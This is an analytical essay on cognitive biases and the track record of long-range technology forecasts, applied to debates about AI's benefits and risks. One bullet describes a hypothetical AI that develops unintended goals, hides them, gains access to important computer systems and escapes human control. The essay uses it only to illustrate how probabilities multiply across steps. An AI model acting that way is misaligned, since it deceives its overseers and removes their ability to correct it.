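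The overall outcome is an exception. Human extinction would end every benefit, so anyone who raises the probability of extinction must lower the probability of lasting prosperity. A risk advocate who expects great benefits from AI until disaster strikes is not using the affect heuristic, and neither is a booster who takes the dangers seriously but expects engineers to solve them. Respondents to an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults also saw both risks and benefits in AI (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026).

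### When balanced information divides people

When people familiar with a technology agree more about its benefits than other people do, their knowledge may not be the cause. In polling on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, 81% of Americans who had heard at least something about it thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, doubted that knowledge explained the difference. People familiar with nanotechnology were also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage, and learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to have reduced those worries.

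Kahan and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,862 people. About 1,500 read only a brief definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read one paragraph on its possible benefits, such as better medical treatments and cheaper energy, and another on its possible risks, such as harm from breathing in the particles. Everyone then rated whether the benefits or the risks would be greater on a four-point scale, with higher numbers for more favourable views.

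The average barely changed, at 2.66 without the two paragraphs and 2.65 with them. But the information moved people with different values in opposite directions. People whose questionnaire answers favoured both individual freedom and traditional authority averaged 2.65 without the information and 2.81 with it. Those who favoured both equality and collective responsibility averaged 2.73 without it and 2.57 with it. The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), concluded that familiarity alone was unlikely to win public support. However, each shift was only 0.16 points, and the shifts were statistically significant only under a lenient test that assumed in advance which way each group would move.

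It is also unclear whether this was motivated reasoning. People who have seen companies hide the dangers of earlier products may have good grounds to take a warning about nanoparticles seriously, while people who have seen many scares come to nothing may have good grounds to discount it. After reading the same balanced text, their views can diverge even if neither group wants a particular answer. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), a study of how AI systems analyse data, makes the same distinction, since prior beliefs can lead an honest analyst to the same conclusion as a motivated one. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine how the analyst reached the conclusion, such as whether they searched for evidence selectively or checked unwelcome results more harshly than welcome ones.

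One way around the problem is to ask people what a set of figures shows, since that question has a correct answer whatever they believed beforehand. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 Americans the results of an imaginary study of a skin cream for rashes. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse, while among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The figures suggest that the cream did harm, because 75% of users improved compared with 84% of non-users, although the 223 stands out. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime rising or falling as the outcome.

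People with better numerical skills were more likely to read the figures on the cream correctly. On the gun ban, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Among highly numerate participants, those whose side the figures supported were 45 percentage points more likely to read them correctly than those whose side the figures contradicted. Among less numerate participants, the gap was 25 points. Highly numerate people seemed to use their skill to find the flaw in a first impression only when they disliked that impression.

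Attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), using a large sample selected to represent the US population, found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. If they are right, being good with numbers neither worsens the bias nor protects against it, and AI researchers in any camp would still have reason to doubt that technical skill makes their forecasts impartial.

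Information does not always divide an audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk to human survival from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less. The audience had chosen to attend, and some may have wanted to seem open to persuasion when they answered the second time. Kahan and colleagues had used separate groups to avoid this second problem. The increase in the median also does not show whether the audience had learned something or had heard a persuasive speaker.

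### Whether both sides are equally biased

The largest test of whether opposing camps are equally prone to motivated reasoning comes from American politics. Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, combined 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. In a typical experiment, everyone judges the same material, such as a welfare proposal, but half are told it comes from one party and half that it comes from the other. Partisan bias is the difference between people's ratings when the material favours their side and when it favours the other side.

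Ditto and colleagues expressed the bias as a correlation, which was 0.245 overall. This is equivalent to a gap of about half a standard deviation between the ratings of congenial and uncongenial material. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost (2019) objected that this result does not show that the two sides are equally biased. Most of the original researchers were not looking for differences between left and right, and they chose topics and materials that would provoke both. Baron and Jost also argued that much of the "bias" might be reasonable. A person with good grounds for a belief should be more suspicious of a study that contradicts it, so an experiment needs some standard of accuracy to show that the suspicion is an error. They thought that other research, on traits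 such as dogmatism and willingness to reflect, showed that conservatives are more biased in general.

In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and colleagues replied that the experiments covered central issues in American politics, and that a fair comparison has to give both sides the same motive and opportunity to be biased. They had also chosen the designs in which prior beliefs were least able to explain the results.

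The reply is a good defence of the comparison as a measure of how people treat unwelcome information when they meet it. But the experimenters created the equal opportunity, and outside the laboratory one side may have far more unwelcome information to deal with.

Suppose ten equally good studies of a technology exist, and eight find danger while two find safety. An impartial reader would put 80% of the weight of evidence on danger. Two camps are equally biased, because each gives half weight to any study it dislikes. The camp that expects danger counts the studies as eight for danger and one for safety, so it puts 89% of the weight on danger, which is 9 percentage points too high. The camp that expects safety counts them as four for danger and two for safety, so it puts 67% on danger, which is 13 points too low. If eight of the studies had found safety instead, the sizes of the errors would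 be reversed. A laboratory task that gave each camp one welcome and one unwelcome study would have given both camps the same bias score.

The experiments on liberals and conservatives may also apply poorly to the AI debate. The Wisconsin survey found that AI was not a politically polarised issue, although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to protect the public interest. Boosters and risk advocates are often specialists with careers and money at stake, so they have motives that most survey participants do not.

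### Detailed stories about the future

Forecasts of very good and very bad futures often take the form of stories, and added details can make a story more persuasive even though they can never make it more likely. For example, a deadly flood caused by an earthquake can't be more likely than a deadly flood from any cause. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people regularly judge the more detailed event to be more likely, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

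Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. When they asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Critics reply that some participants may take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. Wording does affect the answers. On a different question, about men with heart attacks, Tversky and Kahneman found that the share of people who wrongly gave the more specific description a higher figure fell from 65% to 25% when they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description instead of asking for percentages.

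That objection is weaker when different people judge the two descriptions, because nobody sees both. One group of students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

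Professional forecasters made the same error in a similar test. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982, some of the 115 participating analysts from companies, universities and research institutes estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average was 0.14%. Others estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of US-Soviet relations, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

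The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by supplying a cause. The two averages cannot both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. Reading about an invasion may have led the second group to give too high a figure, or the first group may have missed an important way relations could break down and given too low a figure.

Longer stories have more room for this error. Consider two stories about AI, each in five steps:

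- In the good story, AI learns to do medical research as well as scientists, its makers keep it under control, it finds cures for common diseases, regulators approve them, and prices fall far enough for most people to benefit.
- In the bad story, AI learns to do the same research, it develops goals its makers did not intend, it hides them, it gains access to important computer systems, and people fail to stop it.

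If each of the five steps in a story has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, the whole story has a 33% chance (0.8⁵), whether it ends in cures or catastrophe. A listener who finds every step convincing may think the ending is also about 80% likely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI risk advocate, argued in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, that a vivid future history can lead people to accept a large set of unsupported claims because a few of them sound strong. This warning applies as much to risk advocates' scenarios as to those of boosters.

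### Steps that depend on each other, and outcomes with many routes

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also give an answer that is much too low. The calculation works only if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, and forecasters can easily forget this and judge each step separately. Suppose each of the five steps has an 80% chance on its own. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is 33%. But if they all depend on the same thing, such as whether AI becomes extremely capable, they may tend to happen together, and the chance of all five could be as high as 80%. It could also be close to zero if some steps make others unlikely.

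Small errors at each step of a forecast can also compound. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) divided one path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the steps before it. Their product is about 5%. Raising every probability by 10 percentage points (with the last capped at 100%) would make it about 13%, and lowering every one by 10 points would make it less than 2%. A forecaster who is slightly too cautious or slightly too alarmed at every step can therefore end up far from the right answer, even though each number looks reasonable. Breaking a forecast into steps makes its assumptions easier to criticise, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects every step.

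A related mistake is to treat one route to an outcome as the only route. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance of leading to the same result, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Showing that any one of the routes is far-fetched would barely change this figure. In an experiment on bets, Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) found that people misjudge such combinations in a consistent way:

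| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing it each time | 48% |
| Draw a red marble once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, replacing it each time | 52% |

Most people preferred the first bet to the second, and the second to the third, the reverse of the correct order. They overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

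People who warn about AI risk often say that critics make the second of these errors when they attack a single disaster story, since AI could cause a catastrophe through war, accident, misuse or loss of control. This is a fair point if the routes are real and reasonably independent. A danger with a constant 1% chance each year has a 39% chance of occurring at least once in fifty years. Boosters can make the same argument about benefits, because many different discoveries could make people healthier or richer. In both cases the total probability depends on how likely each route is, and a long list of routes adds little if they all require the same unlikely breakthrough.

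### Underestimating exponential growth

The last error affects capability forecasts in particular. A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same percentage in each period, so the amount added keeps getting larger. At 10% a year, 100 dollars becomes about 4,500 dollars after forty years. Someone who instead adds 10 dollars every year would expect only 500. McKenzie and Liersch (2011) found that most participants in an experiment on retirement savings expected savings to grow in a straight line over forty years.

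Wagenaar and Sagaria had found the same exponential growth bias in 1975, when they asked people to predict rising levels of pollution. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a dissertation on how people judge progress in AI, reports that the error appeared whether people saw the figures in tables or graphs. It also gives the example of a disease that begins with one person and doubles its total number of cases every day. After 27 days the disease has infected less than 1% of the world's population, and a week later it has infected everyone.

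The bias can lead people to dismiss a danger that is still small. In studies early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that Americans tended to think the virus spread linearly. Helping participants avoid this mistake increased their support for social distancing.

Meikle argued that people would make the same mistake about AI, because the computing power behind it had grown exponentially. A dollar bought one transistor, the basic component of a computer chip, in 1968 and ten million in 2002, so the number doubled about every year and a half. People who expect straight-line progress will tend to place both the benefits and the dangers of AI too far in the future. This error therefore favours the capability sceptics' view, and both boosters and risk advocates can cite it against them. Some past forecasts did underestimate AI progress, though they could have done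 so for many other reasons.

Meikle also predicted that motivated reasoning would lead people to accept the welcome consequences of fast progress and reject the unwelcome ones. That would make it easier for boosters to persuade the public and harder for risk advocates. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, list exponential growth bias among the reasons messages about extinction have failed to produce a lasting public campaign. Several of them work for campaign and policy organisations, and a campaigner may find it easier to blame the audience's psychology than to ask whether the message was convincing. People's tendency to underestimate exponential growth is also not evidence that any particular warning is correct.

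Knowing about exponential growth can also cause the opposite error, overestimating future growth, because exponential growth rarely continues forever. The disease in Meikle's example runs out of people to infect by day 34, but a forecaster who kept doubling would predict about 550 billion cases by day 40. AI development could run into limits too, such as shortages of chips or electricity, and a forecaster can't tell from a steep curve where those limits are. Doubling computing power doesn't necessarily double what AI can do, let alone the good or harm that follows, so a forecaster has to argue for each of those links separately.

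## Scored records of long-range technology forecasts

Several researchers have collected technology forecasts made decades ago and counted how many came true. The hit rates they found range from 14% to 76%. Much of that gap comes from differences in scoring rules, so a hit rate means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, one of the earliest counts, Wise (1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions studied had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field did not improve it at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasters went wrong mainly by expecting too much change.

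### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they called very likely in the last third of the 20th century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities rate each prediction on a five-point scale: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for something that had not happened yet, 4 for a wrong prediction and 5 for an absurd one. A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

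About 45% of the forecasts on the list passed. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The rule was stricter than it looks, because an item failed if seven experts gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were accurate, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computing and communication equipment was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so forecasters only had to assume that the trend would continue. The trend did continue, but nobody could be sure of that in 1967.

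The book is also unusual in stating how confident its authors were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90–95% of the list to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. Giving every item a 90% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from giving every item 50%.

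On a milder reading, Kahn and Wiener meant only that most of the items had a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90%. Muehlhauser doubts this because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described their odds on these as even, give or take a factor of five, so some of them could have had a probability as high as 83%. The 100 "very likely" innovations should then have had higher probabilities still. Kahn and Wiener also deny in the book that they are trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, which is hard to reconcile with a list of 100 predictions. The milder reading reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it, since even a 65% chance for every item would have given a Brier score of 0.29.

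It is harder to say whether 45% was a poor result. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so there is no other forecast to compare with the list.

### Studies with higher and lower hit rates

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a technology forecast as successful if the event happened close to the predicted year. They allowed an error in either direction of 30% of the time between the forecast and that year, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that Fye and colleagues found a success rate of 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead, but only 14% for longer-range forecasts.

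Mullins, a co-author of that study, later applied the same 30% rule to forecasts on a wider range of subjects, including population, the economy, energy and technology. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, chose the documents, partly for their analytical rigour. Sixteen of them contained 761 forecasts that were clear enough to check and looked at least ten years ahead. The team could establish the outcomes of 435, and analysed 423 after removing 12 with extreme timing errors. About 36% of the 423 succeeded.

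Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much higher figure. They took 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from five 1990s sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, the papers of an Army planning project, and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world. They accepted a technology if a complete system had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally. They could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. In a 2025 update, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition.

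| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Had come true or was on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations from one book of 1967 | Average expert rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts | Happened within 30% of the predicted time | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
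| Mullins | 423 forecasts on six subjects | Happened within 30% of the predicted time | About 36% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about warfare in 2020 | Existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

### Why the hit rates differ

The studies probably differ most in how they treated dates. If someone forecast in 1996 that soldiers would have a certain weapon in 2020, the 30% rule would require it to arrive between about 2013 and 2027. If armies started using it in 2005, Mullins would record a failure, because the forecast was 15 years out. Kott and Perconti would record a complete success, because the weapon existed by 2020. Their rule suits an army deciding what to research, but it cannot identify forecasts that were far too cautious.

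A researcher could raise the hit rate of even a worthless method by widening the window within which a forecast counts as correct. Mullins calculated how often someone would succeed by picking years at random, assuming that every event happened within a 59-year period. The guesser would be right 8% of the time with a window of 10%, 21% with a window of 30%, and 60% with a window of 100%.

Partial credit explains little of the gap. The Army scientists' final scores were 0 or 1 for 71 of the 81 statements, and if only scores above one half counted as successes, the hit rate would be 73% instead of 76%. Kott and Perconti get 89% by counting as correct any statement that pointed to an area of active and advancing research. This is a much weaker test, because research can stay active for decades without producing anything that works.

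Researchers also had to decide how to score cautious wording. Kott and Perconti removed the caveats, so that "X may be possible by 2020 if research goes well" became "X will be available by 2020". Mullins discarded forecasts that used words such as "may" or "could", and treated anything "likely" or "probable" as a firm prediction. Both methods simplify scoring but discard the information needed to measure calibration. Under these rules, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who calls a hundred events 65% likely will be marked wrong about 35 times, so a low hit rate doesn't by itself show overconfidence. The evidence that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident is stronger because they gave some indication of how sure they were.

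Measured accuracy also depends heavily on which documents are scored. Among the documents in Mullins's study with at least 20 scored forecasts, the hit rate ranged from 16% for a 1964 RAND survey of experts to 68% for a NASA study of space technology. *The Year 2000* had a hit rate of 38%, somewhat below the figure from Albright's panel, though the two studies may not have scored the same passages.

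This variation weakens one of the study's best-known findings, which compares methods of forecasting:

| Method | Successes | Forecasts analysed | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending trends in numerical data | 38 | 78 | 49% |
| Judging trends without numerical data | 15 | 36 | 42% |
| Computer or mathematical models | 41 | 107 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 40 | 128 | 31% |
| Asking experts | 10 | 58 | 17% |
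| Guessing at random (calculated) | – | – | 21% |

Almost all of the experts' forecasts came from the 1964 RAND survey, so their very poor result may mean that this one survey went badly rather than that asking experts is a bad method. Similarly, every forecast in the second row of the table came from a single NASA document.

Mullins concluded that all the methods did better than guessing, but this doesn't follow for the experts. The statistical test could show only that a method was significantly worse than guessing, and failing to show that is not evidence that the method was better. In an appendix analysis that keeps the 12 outliers, the experts did significantly worse than the guesser. However, the comparison favors the guesser, because its events all happen eventually, while real forecasters also lose marks for events that never happen.

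Kott and Perconti left nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval and air systems, and anything too secret to judge from public sources out of their sample. They also pooled statements from forecasters who disagreed, so the average of 76% is not any one person's record. For example, one source expected combat aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another said that laser weapons would not be available on aircraft at all. All ten judges were civilian employees of the Army, which funds this kind of research, though they judged independently of one another.

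Their results do support Albright's finding that forecasters did best with information technology. Forecasts about sensors, communications, computing and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about guns, armour, vehicles and other physical systems averaged 0.65.

These scores all leave out inventions that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation, because an army can suffer as much from failing to foresee a weapon as from expecting one that never arrives. A forecaster can make ten safe predictions, get a perfect score, and still miss the most important technology of the period.

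### Distance and timing

Fye and colleagues found that the accuracy of technology forecasts fell steeply beyond ten years, but Mullins found no such fall. In Mullins's study, the hit rate was 34% for forecasts of ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 37% for more than 20 years.

The 30% rule helps to explain the flat result, because it gives longer forecasts a wider window. A ten-year forecast has a window of seven years and a thirty-year forecast has one of 19. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and 32% of the time at thirty. Accuracy relative to guessing therefore fell with distance, since the 34% hit rate at ten years is nearly three times what guessing would achieve, while the 37% rate at more than twenty years is not far above it.

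That cannot be the whole explanation, because Fye and colleagues used the same rule and still found a fall. They studied only technology forecasts and removed those for more than 20 years ahead as outliers. About 60% of Mullins's forecasts were for more than 20 years ahead, and many of them were about population, which changes slowly and is easier to project. The two samples differ too much for either result to count as a general law.

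Mullins found that events were about as likely to come earlier than forecast as later. Combining the averages for all the methods shows events happening only about one year sooner than forecast, and about half of this difference comes from the RAND experts. However, the calculation covers only the 236 forecasts for which the team could date the event. Counting events that never happened would shift the balance towards forecasts that predicted too early a date.

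Nine of the twelve excluded outliers err in the opposite direction, with the event happening more than 23 years before the predicted date. In five, the event had already happened when the forecast appeared. The RAND experts, for example, predicted in 1964 that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. The team assumed that it had probably misunderstood the experts in such cases.

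Neither camp in the AI debate can therefore appeal to a general rule that technology arrives later, or sooner, than people expect. Whether forecasts are too early or too late seems to depend on the forecasters and the subject, and the answer can change with how researchers treat predicted events that never happened.

### Grading famous futurists

People who have graded individual futurists disagree even more. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu reviewed the records of well-known futurists, choosing most of them from a Wikipedia list so that he wouldn't favor accurate or inaccurate forecasters. The best known is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects computing power and many other things to grow exponentially. Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis claimed that 127 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions, or 86%, were correct or essentially correct. Luu graded the list Diamandis cited and found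 only 4 of the 59 gradable predictions correct, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, and Patrick Dixon, the most accurate futurist with enough clear predictions to score, got 10%.

Luu graded the predictions exactly as written. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized computers existed, though a more lenient grader might have given it a quarter of a mark. The correct predictions were mostly unexciting, such as continued economic growth without a global collapse.

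Kurzweil's forecasts of life expectancy show how the errors arose. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. At that rate, people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking as they aged. According to Luu, the actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the growth was steady or slowing. Kurzweil had rounded the figure up and then assumed that the gains would accelerate. By 2016, 15 years after the original forecast, Kurzweil had postponed the predicted date by 18 years, to 2029.

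Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* took a much more favourable view the same year. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this century the most important in history, and critics replied that people who make such forecasts are usually wrong. To test this, he commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb used only their non-fiction and interviews because the three were famous for their storytelling rather than their accuracy.

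Arb marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". The table gives the results for predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Arb also rated how surprising each prediction would have been at the time, and the last column covers only the most surprising ones.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous cases | Hit rate on the most surprising predictions |
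|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on their telephone screens. He also predicted that vehicles would travel a foot or two above the ground. Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad.

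### What the two graders dispute

Luu objects that Karnofsky should not have left out the ambiguous cases, because a near miss is still a miss. If every ambiguous case in the table counted as wrong, the hit rates would fall to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. Luu accepts that these are still far above the 3–10% of Luu's futurists.

A more serious objection is that Arb graded statements that Luu would not have counted as predictions. Luu found that Arb had marked a series of questions about computers in sport as "unambiguously right", although the questions did not assert anything. Arb also gave credit for statements that an existing trend would become somewhat more important. If vague statements nearly always count as right, writers can improve their scores by being vague.

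Strict grading is also biased, because it can count correct predictions as wrong. A contributor to the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, which reports an earlier scoring effort, pointed out that graders sometimes misread unclear predictions. Most random predictions are false, so a misread prediction will usually look wrong. Gavin Leech, who worked on the Arb study, often smirked at a claim from the 1950s and then realised that it had come true under a different name. A hurried grader might have marked it wrong.

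Graders who follow the same rules don't always agree. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* (Spicer, 2025) used an AI language model to score one of Asimov's articles by a method based on Arb's. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that appeared in both sets.

Kurzweil is the only futurist whom both graders, Karnofsky and Luu, discuss, and they disagree about how to tally the ratings of his predictions. Volunteers rated 105 of his predictions for 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky relied on a count of all the individual ratings, 52% of which were "false". According to Luu, 12% of the individual ratings were "true", but only 3 of the 105 predictions had an average rating that rounded to "true".

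Luu doesn't mention that averaging makes both clear successes and clear failures rarer, because a prediction's average falls towards the middle of the scale when volunteers disagree about it. By Luu's method, 32 of the 105 predictions (30%) count as false, compared with 52% of the individual ratings. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 look poor either way, and Karnofsky also describes them as much worse than the ones for 2009.

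Karnofsky and Luu apply different standards of success. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark and that "fine" is a judgement call. Being right half the time may be impressive for surprising developments 50 years away, though it would not be for coin tosses. Karnofsky reasons that if novelists did this well with little effort, people who study AI carefully are worth listening to. Luu replies that adding probabilities to a guess does not make it careful, and accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding the evidence toward a preferred conclusion.

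Luu is right that the figures from the two exercises are not comparable, and this limits both arguments. Arb gave credit for loose statements, so we cannot conclude from Arb's results that a typical futurist is right nearly half the time. Luu's results come mostly from bold popularisers graded by a very strict rule, which is not enough to show that long-range forecasting is hopeless. Both sets of results suggest that a reader should ignore any futurist's own estimate of their accuracy.

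### Experts with one big idea

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these grading problems by writing the questions in advance. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Over about two decades they made more than 80,000 forecasts. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth rate rising, falling or staying about the same, and the experts gave each a probability. Because the probabilities were explicit, Tetlock could measure calibration as well as count correct forecasts.

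On average, the experts did slightly worse than if they had given all three outcomes an equal chance, and much worse than simple statistical rules that extended past trends. In a later passage that Luu quotes, Tetlock says their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Nearly all the forecasts about AI's long-run effects extend more than five years ahead.

The more accurate experts differed from the others mainly in how they reasoned. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's names for two styles of thought. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many smaller ones and change their minds more readily. Hedgehogs were less accurate and more confident. They did worst on long-range questions in their own fields, where they knew enough to keep finding reasons why their big idea applied.

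Hedgehogs, the experts who reasoned from one big idea, disagreed about which idea was right. Some believed that the world was running out of resources, and others that human ingenuity would always find substitutes and keep growth going. Tetlock found that accuracy depended little on whether experts were optimists or pessimists, or on the left or the right, and much more on how they reasoned. This is some of the best evidence that people who expect boundless growth and people who expect collapse can make the same kind of error. It doesn't show that their errors about any particular technology are equally large, because the questions were mostly about politics and economics over a few years.

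When their forecasts failed, hedgehogs often said they had been almost right, or right about everything except the date. Kurzweil's moving date for life extension is an example from technology. This defence is sometimes true, because a predicted event can still happen later than forecast, but someone who always uses it can never learn that the underlying idea was wrong.

Luu reached a similar conclusion about futurists, most of whom applied an idea such as exponential growth to subjects they knew little about. Luu wrote almost all of the review before reading other people's evaluations of forecasting methods, so the agreement with Tetlock is at least partly independent. Luu also found that some people with deep technical knowledge did much better. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s foresaw in detail how web browsers would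 threaten their business.

These successes may not contradict Wise's finding that expertise in a field did not help. Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory, knowing they had been right, and admits that this could distort the comparison. Yegge was mostly forecasting five to ten years ahead, and Microsoft's leaders had private information about an industry they were helping to shape. An AI researcher may have the same advantages when forecasting next year's systems, but those advantages are much less useful for predicting how whole societies will respond over several decades.

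### Technologies are easier to predict than their effects

Wise also separated predictions of new technologies from predictions of what the technologies would do, and found that the predictions of effects were significantly less accurate. Arb's data contain a similar comparison. Arb sorted predictions by whether they were about what a technology could do or about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky reports hit rates for all the predictions and for the capability predictions alone, and subtracting one set from the other gives the rest:

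| Writer | Capability predictions that were right | Economic and cultural predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three writers did worse on the economy and culture than on capabilities. Together, they were right about 51% of the capability predictions and 35% of the others, excluding ambiguous cases. The sample is small, Clarke's predictions dominate it, and graders may find social predictions harder to judge. Still, the pattern agrees with Wise's result for a different period and different forecasters.

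Mullins offers weaker support. Forecasts about the economy succeeded only 18% of the time, the lowest rate of any subject, compared with 37% for technology. But most of the economic forecasts were about growth or output, not what a particular invention would do, and more than half came from scenario exercises, which did poorly in general.

An example from Luu's review shows how a forecaster can get a capability right and its effect wrong. Dixon correctly expected telephone lines to become much cheaper, and concluded that people would have many lines in their homes. People bought mobile phones instead. The conclusion depended on what else people would be able to buy and what they would want, as well as on the price of lines.

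Anyone who says that AI will turn out well or badly is making this harder kind of forecast. Neither Arb nor Mullins scored hopeful and fearful predictions separately, so their hit rates for technology in general don't show whether boosters or risk advocates forecast effects better. Luu looked briefly at well-known pessimists, including writers who raised environmental alarms, and found them no more accurate than the optimists. Many of their predictions were too vague to score, and the pessimists who were specific mostly predicted collapses or grim futures that have not happened.

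## How past warnings about technology turned out

The pessimists in Luu's review mostly forecast the collapse of whole societies. Most warnings about technology are narrower, such as claims that a sweetener causes cancer or that a pesticide kills birds, and scientists can usually check them within a few decades.

Two studies have judged dozens of these warnings in hindsight. One found that 13 of 31 were false alarms, or warnings of a harm that was not real. The other examined 88 cases that critics had dismissed as needless scares, and agreed with the critics about only four. The difference comes largely from how the researchers chose their cases and what they counted as a false alarm.

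### Thirty-one controversies

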